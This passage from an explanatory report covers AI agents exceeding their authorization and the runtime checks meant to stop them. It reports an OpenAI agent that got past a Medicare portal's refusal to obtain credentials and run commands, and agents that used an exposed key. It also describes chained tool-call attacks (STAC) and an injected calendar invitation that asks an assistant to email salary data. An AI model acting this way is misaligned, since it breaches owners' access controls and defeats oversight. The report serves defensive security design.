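| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5% | 23.6% | 62.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 70.7% | 38.9% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7% | 16.8% | 53.3% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9% | 2.9% | 25.1% |

The six most capable models each completed at least 90% of the tasks, and their drift rates ranged from 0.43 to 0.61. They were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five Qwen models, the smallest of which has 4 billion parameters. None is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the benchmark does not show whether the strongest models drift more or less.

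No model combined high completion with low drift. Ministral-3-14B had the highest rate of completing tasks within bounds, 23 percentage points above Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Sonnet completed more tasks overall. Llama-4-Maverick's low drift rate is weak evidence of caution, because the model seldom finished the task even when it stayed within bounds.

Models that completed more tasks also tended to drift more, with a correlation of 0.86 across the 13 models. But this doesn't show that capability causes drift. When Cao and colleagues compared individual runs and accounted for model family and area of work, successful runs were hardly more likely to drift than unsuccessful ones. Model size doesn't explain the pattern either. Drift rose from 45% to 61% between the Qwen models with 4 billion and 35 billion parameters, but the one with 397 billion had the lowest rate in the family.

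The way the benchmark was built may also have affected the ranking. Two models' behavior determined which tasks were selected: Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which drifted most, and Llama-3.3-70B, which drifted much less. Since Llama-3.3-70B drifted much less, the selection can't account for all of the difference between models, but it does make the figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B less comparable with the rest.

#### Drift was usually avoidable

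Cao and colleagues checked whether the tasks could be completed without drifting, because high drift rates would mean little if they couldn't. For 86.18% of the 644 tasks they analyzed, an agent did so in at least one run.

That figure is a best case, since eight models had up to four attempts each at every task. On average, 33.7% of the runs on a task were clean successes. There were 89 tasks with no clean success. In 54 of them, no model completed the task at all. Models completed the other 35 only by drifting, and the compliant path may not have worked in those tasks.

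Drift was also consistent across repeated runs. The three models with drift rates above 50% drifted in about 83% to 86% of runs on tasks where they drifted at least once. A company that tested one of these models several times on its own tasks would have a good chance of finding the problem. Impersonating an agent's owner in *Agents of Chaos* was less predictable, since it succeeded after several failed attempts.

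#### Agents collect too much data early

Unauthorized access to data was the most common kind of drift for almost every model. It mostly happened between about 20% and 50% of the way through a run, when agents were gathering context. Later, at around 60% to 80%, agents tended to widen the task or extend its duration. Most unauthorized tool use came after 70%.

The early reads are a particular problem because whatever the agent has read stays in its prompt. Any later message or file can disclose it, as the board minutes example shows. Deleting the final summary would not undo the access.

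Cao and colleagues also used a language model to match drift actions to data protection and cybersecurity laws in the European Union, mainland China, Singapore and Hong Kong. The EU's data minimization rule, which limits personal data to what the purpose requires, was the most frequent match for all 13 models. The researchers don't present the matches as evidence that anyone broke the law.

#### A scaffold that reduced drift and completion together

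A scaffold is the software around a model that organizes its work. Cao and colleagues tried one called Planner-Executor, which separates making a plan from carrying it out. It seems a natural remedy for an agent that follows suggestions in tool results, since the plan exists before most of those results arrive. They tested it on four models:

| Model | Drift: basic software | Drift: Planner-Executor | Completion: basic software | Completion: Planner-Executor |
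|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60.5% | 7.7% | 92.5% | 24.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 43.4% | 25.6% | 91.9% | 43.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 38.9% | 6.6% | 70.7% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 20.8% | 38.8% | 29.2% |

Drift fell sharply for two models and moderately for a third, but all three completed less than half as many tasks as before. Llama-3.1-8B drifted more and completed fewer tasks. Most of the apparent gain in safety seems to come from agents stopping work early, which gives them fewer chances to cross a boundary.

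A lighter scaffold, ReAct, has the model alternate between written reasoning and tool calls. It helped Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that drifted most. That model's drift rate fell to 30.4% and its completion rate to 72.8%, and the published rates imply that it completed about 46% of tasks without drifting, up from 37%. This result is an exception to Cao and colleagues' conclusion that neither scaffold improved safety while preserving compliant work. The other three models completed fewer tasks without drifting when they used ReAct, so it isn't a general solution.

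#### How sound the tasks are

A person audited 20 randomly chosen tasks. All 20 had natural instructions and well-designed temptations, but only 14 (70%) had a feasible compliant path, and 14 had valid success criteria. Twelve tasks passed every part of the audit.

The test for a feasible path required every step to be necessary and every argument to come from the instructions or an earlier tool result, so a task could fail the test even if an agent had a reasonable way to finish it. Still, an audit of 20 tasks by one person leaves considerable uncertainty about the other 628. Some of the measured drift may come from tasks where staying within bounds was harder than assumed in the benchmark.

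The boundaries are also debatable. In some companies, reading a customer's history before writing to them is ordinary diligence. The benchmark counts it as drift because the task didn't need it, so an agent that had learned different norms would get a worse score. The program also misses any unauthorized route that the designers didn't anticipate, because it detects only the violations on its list.

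### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent went well beyond an ordinary research task on a real government website. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that its models accessed Australian government sites in ways they weren't authorized to. The company was running an experimental model for internal training and evaluation, without the full safeguards of its public products. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of the statement, and together with other coverage it gives this sequence:

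1. OpenAI assigned the model a question about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The company says its models are supposed to answer such questions from published statistics.
2. The model tried to get the figures from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and had difficulty. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports the government's account that the portal refused it certain information.
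3. The model examined technical information and source code, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), and found a way to gain non-public access.
4. It ran commands on the service, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files.

The request for public statistics was permitted, but the later steps weren't. This fits the definition of authorization drift, since the agent was pursuing its assigned goal and neither account mentions an attacker. But the boundary was much clearer than in Priya's task. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal's blocks plainly meant "no". If so, better inference about unstated norms wouldn't have been enough, because the agent treated an explicit refusal as an obstacle.

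The boundaries were less obvious in the model's activity at other agencies. OpenAI says agents found an exposed access key for a Victorian health reporting system and used it to retrieve configuration details and aggregate survey results. The company says it is unclear how much of this should have been accessible. At a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, a public mapping tool gave credentials to any visitor's browser, and requests made through it returned job logs and configuration data as well as website details. The credentials worked in both cases, but that didn't authorize the agents to use them.

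The early public accounts described less serious activity than the later one. Information Age quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying the accessed information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the activity on the other agencies' sites appeared to be "entirely normal", with only public information accessed. OpenAI's later, fuller statement added credentials and commands at the Medicare portal, the exposed key in Victoria, and failed attempts to bypass access controls at a fourth agency.

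OpenAI found no evidence that its models had accessed individual patient records, and Marles called the impact relatively minor. But OpenAI did not identify the activity until mid-August, while reviewing earlier runs after another incident, and it told the Australian authorities only in September. It has since added network restrictions and monitoring. Restricting which parts of a site the agent could reach might have stopped the run when it left the published statistics.

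### Chains that an attacker plans

An attacker can also choose the steps deliberately. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), an early test of this, used an automated system to plan chains of two to six tool calls in which every call except the last appeared harmless. In one chain, an agent makes a compressed copy of an important document, removes the original as a duplicate, and later clears out old archives, which destroys the only remaining copy. The agent had no check for another copy before the last deletion.

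The system ran each chain in a simulated environment and corrected calls that didn't work. A language model then wrote ordinary-looking requests to go with the earlier calls. The agent under test received these requests and calls as a conversation that had already taken place. An attacking model had up to three turns to get the agent to make the final call, adapting its requests to the agent's replies.

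Li and colleagues ran 483 such cases against eight models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the attacks succeeded in 80.0% of cases on the first turn and 91.2% by the third. Seven of the eight models ended above 90%. The eighth, Magistral-Small, ended at 77.8% and sometimes lacked the ability to complete the action. Agents explicitly refused in fewer than 4% of cases.

These figures overstate how much the chain itself contributed. On a subset of 390 cases, a single request for the same harmful result succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full method. Breaking the task into steps clearly helped the attacker, but the agents would often have taken the harmful action anyway. The researchers also wrote the earlier steps into the conversation, so the agents didn't choose to take them. The results show how agents respond at the end of a chain, but a real attacker would first have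 to get them to carry out the earlier steps.

Newer tests also suggest that conversation helps attackers, though they don't isolate chains of permitted steps. Attacks in DUMA-Bench succeeded more often in runs with an active user, but those attacks included phishing and poisoned documents. People who attacked GPT-5-Mini after its training on the instruction hierarchy succeeded far less often than the attackers in *STAC*. However, they were trying to make the model break a stated instruction, and a chain of permitted steps may not involve one.

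Li and colleagues also tried to defend GPT-4.1 by changing its instructions. Their best defense told the model to consider the whole conversation before each tool call, identify everyone the call could affect, and refuse if the harms outweighed the benefits. Considering the whole conversation addresses the right problem, since the danger lies in the sequence of steps. The defense reduced the attackers' success rate on the first turn from 87.4% to 58.6%.

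The improvement didn't last. Two turns later, the attacks had succeeded in 86.7% of cases, compared with 93.4% without the defense, and the refusal rate had fallen from 29.8% to 5.8%. Asking the model to summarize the user's intent across the conversation worked less well on the first turn and ended with nearly the same attack success rate, 87.0%. Both defenses relied on the model under attack to judge whether to continue. Li and colleagues tested only defenses written into the prompt, so their results don't show how well a check outside the model would work.

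## Where in the chain to place the check

Software outside the model can check an agent's authority once at the start of a task, on the agent's whole plan, before each step, or after the last step. A check before each step can use only the current tool call (memoryless) or the earlier steps as well (history-aware). These five options let through different amounts of harm, even with the same rules and run.

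Suppose Dana can't open her payslip and asks the support agent to fix it. The agent reads her ticket, looks up her account, exports a list of employees with the same problem to a shared folder, adds Dana to the payroll group, and messages her that the problem is solved.

The company normally lets the agent export lists to the shared folder, but not during a task in which it has looked up someone's account, because personal details could end up in the folder. It never lets the agent add anyone to the payroll group, whose members can open everyone's pay records. The other three steps are allowed.

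### Five placements on one run

The table shows how far the run gets under each placement of the check. Each completed step counts as one effect, since even the two lookups disclose data to the agent.

| Step | Start only | Whole plan | Each step, memoryless | Each step, history-aware | End only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the ticket | Done | Not run | Done | Done | Done |
| Look up the account | Done | Not run | Done | Done | Done |
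| Export the list | Done | Not run | Done | Blocked | Done |
| Join the payroll group | Done | Not run | Blocked | Not run | Done |
| Send the message | Done | Not run | Not run | Not run | Done |
| **Effects committed** | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| **Forbidden effects among them** | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Some of these effects are easier to undo than others. The company can remove Dana from the payroll group, but it can't erase what she read while she was a member. It can delete the exported file, but not the copies that colleagues have made. It can't recall the message, but it can send a correction. The lookups can't be undone either, but they were allowed. The memoryless check leaves the company with one file to clean up, and the history-aware check leaves it with nothing to repair.

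At the start, the company can authenticate Dana and confirm that she may ask about her payslip. Both checks correctly pass, because the agent hasn't yet proposed either forbidden step. Surapani and colleagues consider this kind of advance approval even weaker than a broad OAuth permission, because nobody knows the sequence of calls at the time of approval. The company still needs the check at the start, because the later checks rely on the authenticated login.

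The whole-plan check has the best result in the table, but only because the plan listed all five steps. An agent that plans before it reads anything might list only the two lookups and the message, and decide on the export after seeing the account. That plan would pass. If the software ran only planned calls, it would stop at the export, with two effects committed. If it let the agent add steps without another check, all five effects would go through.

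A check at the end of the chain can draw on the most information, but it can prevent the least harm. The company can use it to identify which effects to reverse, and it may be the only way to find a violation that no earlier rule covered. It could also prevent harm if the software held back every effect until the whole run passed the check, but an agent often needs the real result of one step to choose the next.

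### Why a better list doesn't help

The company could make its memoryless check stricter by banning all exports. That would stop the export in Dana's task, but it would also stop the exports the company wants. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, prove that no fixed list of permitted actions avoids this problem.

Let *a* and *b* be two actions, and let ε be the empty sequence, in which nothing has happened. Suppose the policy permits these sequences and no others:

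L = {ε, *a*, *b*}

Actions *a* and *b* are each acceptable alone, but *a* followed by *b* isn't. When the agent requests *b*, a memoryless check receives the same input whether or not *a* has already happened, so it must return the same result. If it allows *b*, the forbidden sequence can go through, and if it refuses *b*, it also blocks runs where *b* happens without *a*, which the policy permits.

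Zhu and Wang's practical example is an agent that investigates a failed software release. It may select a version of the code that nobody has reviewed, and it may route production traffic, meaning real customers' requests, to the selected version. It may not do both unless someone reviews the code in between. The two runs are:

- Safe: select unreviewed code, record a review, route production traffic.
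- Unsafe: select unreviewed code, route production traffic.

The last request is identical in both runs, and every action is on the permitted list, so a check that doesn't remember earlier steps can't tell the runs apart. Checking the final state would reveal the difference, but by then customers are already using the unreviewed code.

A check that can read the system's current state sometimes doesn't need a history. In the release example, the server's settings might show which version is selected and whether anyone has reviewed it. This doesn't work for Dana's export, because looking up an account changes nothing in the staff directory. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that checks each call against both a snapshot of the current data and a journal of earlier events, because many policies can't be expressed in terms of the current state alone.

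A policy that uses the agent's history can also grant narrower permissions without blocking the task. *Sapien* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to refund whoever sent them money last week. The agent learns the recipient and the amount only when it reads the transactions. A memoryless policy fixed beforehand has to allow payments in general, whereas a history-aware policy can limit the payment to a sender and an amount from that week's records.

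But a value isn't authorized just because it appears in the history. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) considers an agent that has to find a report and send it to Alice. The search result contains the file name the agent needs, but also a request to send a copy to someone else. If the agent handles that person's address in a few ordinary steps, the address will appear several times in the history. The paper's proposed check records that the address came from untrusted text and doesn't count repetition as approval. With the check in place, attacks succeeded in at most 0.63% of cases in the paper's four main test settings. Cerruti and colleagues saw models make the mistake this check guards against, citing an agent's own activity log as a source of permission.

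### What watching a run can enforce

Zhu and Wang build on a much older result. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop it before it violates a policy. He proved that they can enforce only policies with three features:

1. The policy judges each run on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. Once a run has violated the policy, no later step can make it acceptable.
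3. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such a policy a safety property, which requires that some specified bad thing never happens. Basin et al. (2012) note that history-based access control falls within this class.

One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor has two states, "no file read" and "file read". It moves from the first to the second when the program reads a file, and from then on it blocks the program from sending anything. The rule about Dana's export has the same structure, so the check only has to store whether the agent has looked up an account, not a transcript of the whole run. To catch the ten $50 payments that together avoided a manager's approval, the check would have to store a running total for each supplier.

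Some harmful chains fall outside the class, such as the leak in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, where a scheduling assistant's proposal depended on a hospital appointment. No monitor can enforce exactly the rule against such leaks, because finding one requires comparing two runs. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as refusing to send any proposal after the agent has read the details of an appointment, but this also blocks harmless proposals. A monitor also can't guarantee that something good eventually happens, such as the agent fixing Dana's payslip, although it can keep her out of the payroll group.

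Schneider also assumes that the monitor learns of every relevant step, can stop the program, and is protected from tampering by the program. Agents can easily violate these assumptions. Ash, the agent in *Agents of Chaos*, could edit its own instruction files, so any record it kept there of its actions would have been unreliable. Schneider also warns that a rule about sending messages works only if its definition of "send" covers every way to send one. An agent that can run any command on a computer can send messages in a great many ways.

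### A comparison on 96 matched cases

Zhu and Wang compared several checks on 48 pairs of workflows from software, data, administration and infrastructure. The workflows in each pair had the same task, starting state and tools, but one stayed within its authorization while the other drifted outside it through a changed goal, steps in the wrong order, a wider set of resources or an outdated approval.

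All of the checks let all 48 harmless workflows finish. They differed on the 48 that drifted:

| Check | Stopped in time | Found afterwards | Missed | Reached a forbidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless list of actions | 4 | 0 | 44 | 33 |
| List fitted to the current goal | 9 | 0 | 39 | 33 |
| Stated purpose of each step | 9 | 0 | 39 | 33 |
| Final state | 4 | 33 | 11 | 33 |
| History and proposed next steps | 37 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
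| Zhu and Wang's full method | 48 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Fitting the list to the current goal stopped five more workflows than the general list did, but 33 workflows reached a forbidden state with either list. The final check found all 33, but only after the damage was done. The history-aware check prevented all 33 but missed 11 other violations because they didn't show up in the sequence of actions. In five of these, the agent used resources outside its scope. In another five it relied on an outdated approval, and in one it combined separate pieces of work without the required evidence.

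Zhu and Wang's full method combines a check on the plan with a check on each step. A person first approves a contract, which specifies the permitted sequences of actions, the forbidden states and the resources the agent may use. Before the agent adds, replaces or delegates a subgoal, it must submit the change in a structured form. A verifier then checks whether every sequence the new subgoal could produce stays within the contract. The method rejected 38 of the drifted workflows at this point, before they had any protected effect. In another five, which had steps in the wrong order, it allowed the legitimate first steps and refused the next one. It suspended the remaining five until somebody renewed the outdated approval.

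This deals with the main weakness of checking the original plan, which is that agents change their plans. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that a company could instead recheck the whole plan after every change, and that this may be the right choice for small tasks.

The results follow largely from how the researchers set up the test. They wrote the cases and the rules, and no language model chose the actions. The 33 forbidden outcomes therefore show that a memoryless check can fail in this way, but not how often it would in a real company. The perfect score shows that the software applied its rules correctly to these cases.

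The method also covers only tasks a company can describe with a finite set of states and actions. It allows one principal per run, so it rejects a task that combines Dana's authority with her manager's. It relies on a contract that someone has already approved and doesn't derive permissions from ordinary language. Writing a contract for an open-ended request like "sort out my payslip" may be harder than enforcing it.

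Parallel work is another difficulty. If two agents each have ten steps and can take them in any relative order, the number of possible combined sequences is:

20! / (10! × 10!) = 184,756

The software accepts at most 256 sequences for a combined goal and blocks the work if there are more. Within its limits, it authorizes a change of plan in a median of less than 0.1 milliseconds.

### When the facts change after the check

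A correct decision can be out of date by the time the agent acts on it. Suppose the IT manager approves adding Dana to a project group that can open one harmless folder. Before the agent makes the change, a colleague gives the same group access to the payroll files. The agent's history contains nothing new, and the approval still names the right person and group, but adding Dana would now give her access to the payroll files, which the manager didn't approve.

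Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The state of a resource can change between the check and the action, as it did here. The policy can change, for example if the manager withdraws the approval. The arguments can also change, so that the agent carries out a different call from the one somebody approved.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of the problem in agents. It examined 66 tasks from AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks, and found that in 56 of them, one call read something and a later call relied on it not having changed.

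They then tried three remedies with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Rewriting the user's request to discourage vulnerable plans reduced their number only from 55 to 53. A program that looked for risky pairs of calls detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans. Merging the two calls into one tool worked better. It cut the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 in the simulated messaging tasks, mainly because the model no longer had to process the first result before making the second call.

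Together, the three remedies reduced the share of executed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. Lilienthal and Hong don't explain why so few executed runs had a vulnerability when 55 of the 66 plans did. They also measured opportunities for an attack, not successful attacks.

For an agent that uses a web browser, the gap between the check and the action can fall within a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes an agent that finds the right button on a page, but the page changes before the agent clicks, so the click does something else. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, reports that researchers have found exploitable gaps of this kind across ten open-source browser agents.

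Stored approvals can leave a much longer gap. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) traces how eight agents save and reuse a user's approval. In one example, the saved rule keeps the name of a command that changes file permissions but not all of its arguments. A later command with the same name can match the rule even if its other arguments differ from those the user approved.

#### Repeating the decision at commit

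The remedy is to repeat the decision at commit, when the effect takes place. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* proposes that at least one complete and current justification must authorize the exact effect at that moment. The check has to catch both approvals that are out of date and effects that were never approved. In five of the 17 security advisories collected for the paper, an approval remained in force after a relevant change, such as a rewritten script or a tightened policy. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the approval had never covered the effect.

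LangChain and the OpenHands SDK, two common software packages for building agents, carry out an approved call without rereading the approval or the state of the outside system. In a test with LangChain, a check added at commit blocked 28 writes that the unmodified software would have made without authority. Ownership of a resource had changed after the model's last turn, so even a more careful model couldn't have detected the change.

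Zhu and Wang split each protected action into two operations. The first authorizes the action and creates a single-use reservation for that exact action. The second checks that the policy and the relevant state haven't changed since, then carries out the action. If either has changed, the reservation is invalid and the agent must request authorization again. Their proof assumes that neither can change between this check and the moment the action takes effect. In practice, the software that carries out the action usually has to do the check too. For a change to Dana's group membership, that software is the group directory.

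The company must also decide which changes make an approval outdated. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) compares approvals tied to the whole state of a system with approvals tied only to the facts behind the decision. Both versions detected all 15 outdated approvals in a set of constructed cases. In a separate stress test, the whole-state version triggered 74 repeat decisions, while the narrower version triggered none. A company that used the whole-state version might ask its managers to approve the same thing so often that they stopped reading the requests.

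The agent can also change after an approval. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) points out that the agent can get new tools or a different configuration while the policy and the resource stay the same. Cancelling its authority after every change would catch all of these cases but would also reject many harmless updates. Cancelling it only when the list of tools changes would miss other changes, such as those to what the agent may delegate.

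Even a perfect check at commit can't undo what the agent has already done. If the manager withdraws Dana's approval after the agent has added her to the group, the check can only stop the next step.

### Runtime Authorization Consistency checking

Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows*, built a history-aware check for agents that reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol. It runs in the software that controls the agent, after the ordinary permission check and before the call reaches the tool. It works as follows:

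1. A trusted service supplies a grant for the session, which sets out what the user has authorized for this task.
2. When the model proposes a call, the software works out what the call would do from the user's login, the registered description of the tool and the actual arguments. It doesn't rely on the model's explanation.
3. If the call uses the output of an earlier step, the software finds that step in its own records and confirms that the output hasn't changed.
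4. It compares the call with the authority that was left after the earlier step.
5. If the call passes, it runs, and the software records the authority that remains. If the call fails, it doesn't run, and no later step can rely on it.

The authority can shrink during a run but can't grow. Let Res(Bᵢ⁻) be the set of resources available before step *i*, and let Cont(eᵢ) be the set that the step allows later steps to use. The set available afterwards is:

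Res(Bᵢ) = Res(Bᵢ⁻) ∩ Cont(eᵢ)

An intersection is never larger than either of its parts. The same rule applies to the permitted actions and purposes.

In Zhang and colleagues' main example, an employee named Alice asks an assistant to find free times in her calendar. The assistant also has standing access to her email and the company's messaging system. After reading the calendar, it proposes searching her email for messages about the meetings. The ordinary permission check allows this, but the new check blocks it because Alice's grant covers only the calendar. The assistant never reaches the later steps, where it would have written to her colleagues to reschedule.

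#### Results

Zhang and colleagues tested the check on 1,248 constructed workflows, 1,008 of which contained a step that it should block. They compared it with simpler checks:

| Check | Missed, out of 1,008 | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| At the start only | 841 | 83% |
| List of approved tools | 789 | 78% |
| History of resources used | 624 | 62% |
| Approved tools and resource history | 509 | 50% |
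| Runtime Authorization Consistency | 0 | 0% |

The check at the start did badly, as it did in Dana's case. The results also show that keeping a record of earlier steps isn't enough if it contains the wrong information. The resource history listed the files and accounts the agent had used, so it could be used to detect a new one, but not to detect that the agent was using a familiar file for a different purpose or had handed the work to someone who wasn't authorized.

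Zhang and colleagues designed these workflows around the same kinds of violations their rules cover. The zero therefore shows that the software does what they intended, but is weak evidence of how it handles violations they didn't think of.

A second test depended less on the researchers' own rules. A language model given no information about the check wrote 300 plans, and the researchers kept only the decisions where the right answer was clear from the tool calls. Their check blocked 207 of the 223 forbidden calls it encountered (92.8%), while the best simpler check blocked 163 of 237 (68.8%). Neither blocked a legitimate call in this test. Most of the 16 calls that the researchers' check missed involved notes or earlier results whose origin the records didn't show clearly.

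The researchers also connected the check to a real server for reading and writing files. In one case, a user authorized the agent to read and summarize a project file, but the agent then tried to write the summary to a folder for outgoing files. The server would have allowed this, but the check stopped the call before it reached the server. Across 29 steps, the check stopped nine calls and made the right decision every time. Without it, the same plans led to five unauthorized changes to files.

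The check took a median of 0.12 milliseconds per step and less than 0.4 milliseconds in 99% of cases. These times exclude storing records permanently or contacting a separate policy service, but a model usually takes far longer than that to choose its next step.

The check can't detect whether the original grant was too broad. If the company's grant for Dana's request covered every employee's tickets, the agent could read them all without exceeding it. The prototype also rejects any step that draws on more than one earlier step, such as a summary of two separately authorized reports. Agents routinely do this kind of work, so a company would need a rule for combining authority before it could use the check widely.

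### The model, the orchestrating software and the service

A check that runs before each step can be placed in different parts of the system. Its location determines what information it has access to and whether a tool call can bypass it.

Surapani and colleagues illustrate this with a constructed example. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarize the week's meetings. One invitation contains hidden instructions to send the user's salary information to an outside address. After reading the calendar, the assistant proposes two calls, one to fetch the salary record and one to email it.

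In the example, a check in the orchestrating software, which runs the model and passes on its tool calls, refuses both. The user authorized only reading the calendar, and the software has kept a record that the idea for both calls came from an invitation. It doesn't have to recognize the hidden text as an attack. Checks in other places have less to work with:

| Place | Information available | What is missing | How a call can get past |
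|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Everything in the prompt | Evidence of who wrote it | Text in the prompt persuades the model |
| A filter next to the model | Tool name and arguments | Where the arguments came from, unless other software supplies it | A subagent calls the tool by another route |
| The orchestrating software | The task, the earlier steps and the source of each text | Anything that happens outside this software | A component contacts the service directly |
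| A wrapper around one tool | The exact arguments, such as the recipient | The invitation that prompted the call | The tool has a side effect that the arguments don't show |
| The service | The login, the resource and the operation | The user's task and the reason for the call | The call carries a valid login with broad permissions |

Surapani and colleagues don't count the model as an enforcement point, even though it has access to the most text and might well refuse to send the salary data. They exclude it because its compliance is only probable and a refusal leaves no record of a decision under a policy. They do accept that training can reduce the number of unauthorized calls a model proposes.

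The wrapper and the email service can reliably apply simple rules. The wrapper could refuse every recipient outside the company, which would stop the salary email. But it would also stop an email the user had asked to send to a client, because the call's arguments don't distinguish the two. The email service has the same problem. It receives a valid login and an outside address, and unless the call carries information about the task, it must either allow all such emails or refuse them all.

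This case is harder than the one in the example, where the user had asked only for a summary. There, a list of tools limited to those the task required would have blocked both calls without checking any history. If the user had also asked the assistant to email the summary to a client, sending would have been part of the task, and the software would have had to track whether the recipient and the content each came from the user or from the invitation.

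Only the orchestrating software is likely to have that information, but it can check only the calls that pass through it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes the same limit on history-based checks, which can enforce rules across several calls only if the monitor observes those calls. Real systems often leave routes around such checks, such as the tools that the Codex sandbox doesn't cover.

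A check at the service catches calls that take such a detour, because every request for the data must go through the service. The survey describes a system that works at this level and also narrows the gap between check and use. The system identifies the exact object before deciding, then confirms at the moment of use that the operation reaches that object.

Operating systems can also restrict an agent's access to files and networks. This can stop an agent from deleting a home directory, but it can't determine whether a particular email belongs to the user's task.

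Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend using both checks. The orchestrating software checks whether a call fits the task, and the service confirms that the requester may perform the operation. For Dana's request, the orchestrating software would stop the export because it has a record of the account lookup. The group directory would reject the change to the payroll group even if a subagent contacted it directly.

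The directory can do this only if it has a rule against the change or knows that the request comes from Dana. Current platforms often don't pass on her identity. Surapani and colleagues examined Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for running agents in Amazon's cloud, and found that every call goes through a permission check, but the check uses the role assigned to the agent and doesn't include the person who made the request. When one agent calls another, the second works under permissions granted to the role, not a narrower version of what the user delegated.

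## What each check should verify

A check can be in the right place, as in Amazon Bedrock Agents, and still reach the wrong decision because it lacks a fact or gets one from an unreliable source. To decide on a tool call, the software needs five things:

| What the check needs | Reliable source | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| The requester | The authenticated login session | Dana says she is the IT manager, and the agent changes her groups |
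| The agent | A credential that belongs to that agent alone | ServiceNow accepted a secret that was the same for every customer |
| The task | A scope that the user or company approved, stored outside the prompt | A supervising agent restates the task and drops the user's restriction |
| The arguments | The software's own record of where each value came from | Meta's recovery tool emailed a reset link to an address the requester had just supplied |
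| The policy | The rules in force when the call runs | An old approval outlasts the facts behind it |

The task and the policy are easy to confuse because both limit what the agent may do. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a policy that caps an agent's spending at $500 per transaction. If a user asks the agent to pay $100, the cap doesn't entitle it to pay $499. A payment has to satisfy both the policy, which applies to every task, and the scope of the current task, which covers only what this user asked for.

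### The decision rule

An agent working for Dana should be able to do only what Dana may do, what the agent itself may do, and what the task requires. If each of these is a set of actions on particular resources, the agent's permissions are their intersection:

Permitted = Rights(user) ∩ Rights(agent) ∩ Rights(task)

In pseudocode, the whole check could look like this:

```
decide(call, session, agent_credential, task_id):
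    user   = authenticate(session)
    agent  = authenticate(agent_credential)
    task   = load_approved_scope(task_id, user, agent)
    policy = load_current_policy()
    if user, agent, task or policy is missing:
        return REFUSE

    permitted = policy.rights(user) ∩ policy.rights(agent) ∩ task.rights
    if (call.action, call.resource) is not in permitted:
        return REFUSE

    for each argument in call:
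        origin = look_up_origin(argument, task_id)
        if task does not accept this origin for this argument:
            return REFUSE

    return ALLOW
```

The model supplies only the call. The software looks up the user, the task and the origin of each argument in its own records, so nothing Dana types can change them.

Suppose Dana logs in and asks the agent to find out why her laptop request hasn't moved and email her a summary. The approved scope for this task covers reading that ticket and sending one email, whose recipient must come from the staff directory's entry for the logged-in user. The table shows how the rule would treat five calls the agent might propose:

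| Proposed call | Dana may | Agent may | Task needs it | Origin of the argument | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read Dana's laptop ticket | Yes | Yes | Yes | List of tickets under her login | Allow |
| Read a colleague's ticket about the same laptop | No | Yes | No | – | Refuse |
| Read Dana's old ticket about a medical chair | Yes | Yes | No | – | Refuse |
| Open Dana's payslip | Yes | No | No | – | Refuse |
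| Email the summary to an address in a ticket comment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Text by someone else | Refuse |

A check that knew only the service account would have allowed every call except the payslip.

The rule can also be too strict, because companies often use agents to do things that users can't do themselves. Dana can't change her own group membership, so the intersection blocks the change even after the IT manager has approved it. The company can treat the manager as the principal for that one action and use her rights, provided her approval covers this exact change. It shouldn't fall back on the agent's broader rights.

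Some actions also need the agent's own authority, as Hardy's compiler needed its own to write its statistics. An agent that keeps a log for the company has to be able to write to it, even if Dana has no access to it. The company has to decide in advance whose authority each kind of action uses, and the model shouldn't be able to choose.

### Credentials that name both the user and the agent

The rule can't work if the agent and the user share a login. *Back to the Future*, published in August 2026 by the US standards institute NIST, says that people commonly share their passwords with agents, which makes it hard to establish later who did what. An agent that runs on someone's computer under that person's account creates the same problem. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system that operates it.

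NIST also warns against long-lived keys, because anyone who obtains one can use it, and agents carry keys across many tools and networks. It adds that an agent with strictly limited permissions may still find and use credentials that someone left unprotected. OpenAI's agents did this with the exposed key for the health reporting system in Victoria.

OAuth token exchange, a standard from 2020 also known as RFC 8693, lets software swap one token for another that records a delegation. At Dana's company, it could work as follows:

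1. Dana logs in, and the company's authorization server issues a token that names her.
2. The support agent sends the server Dana's token and its own, and asks for permission to read her laptop ticket.
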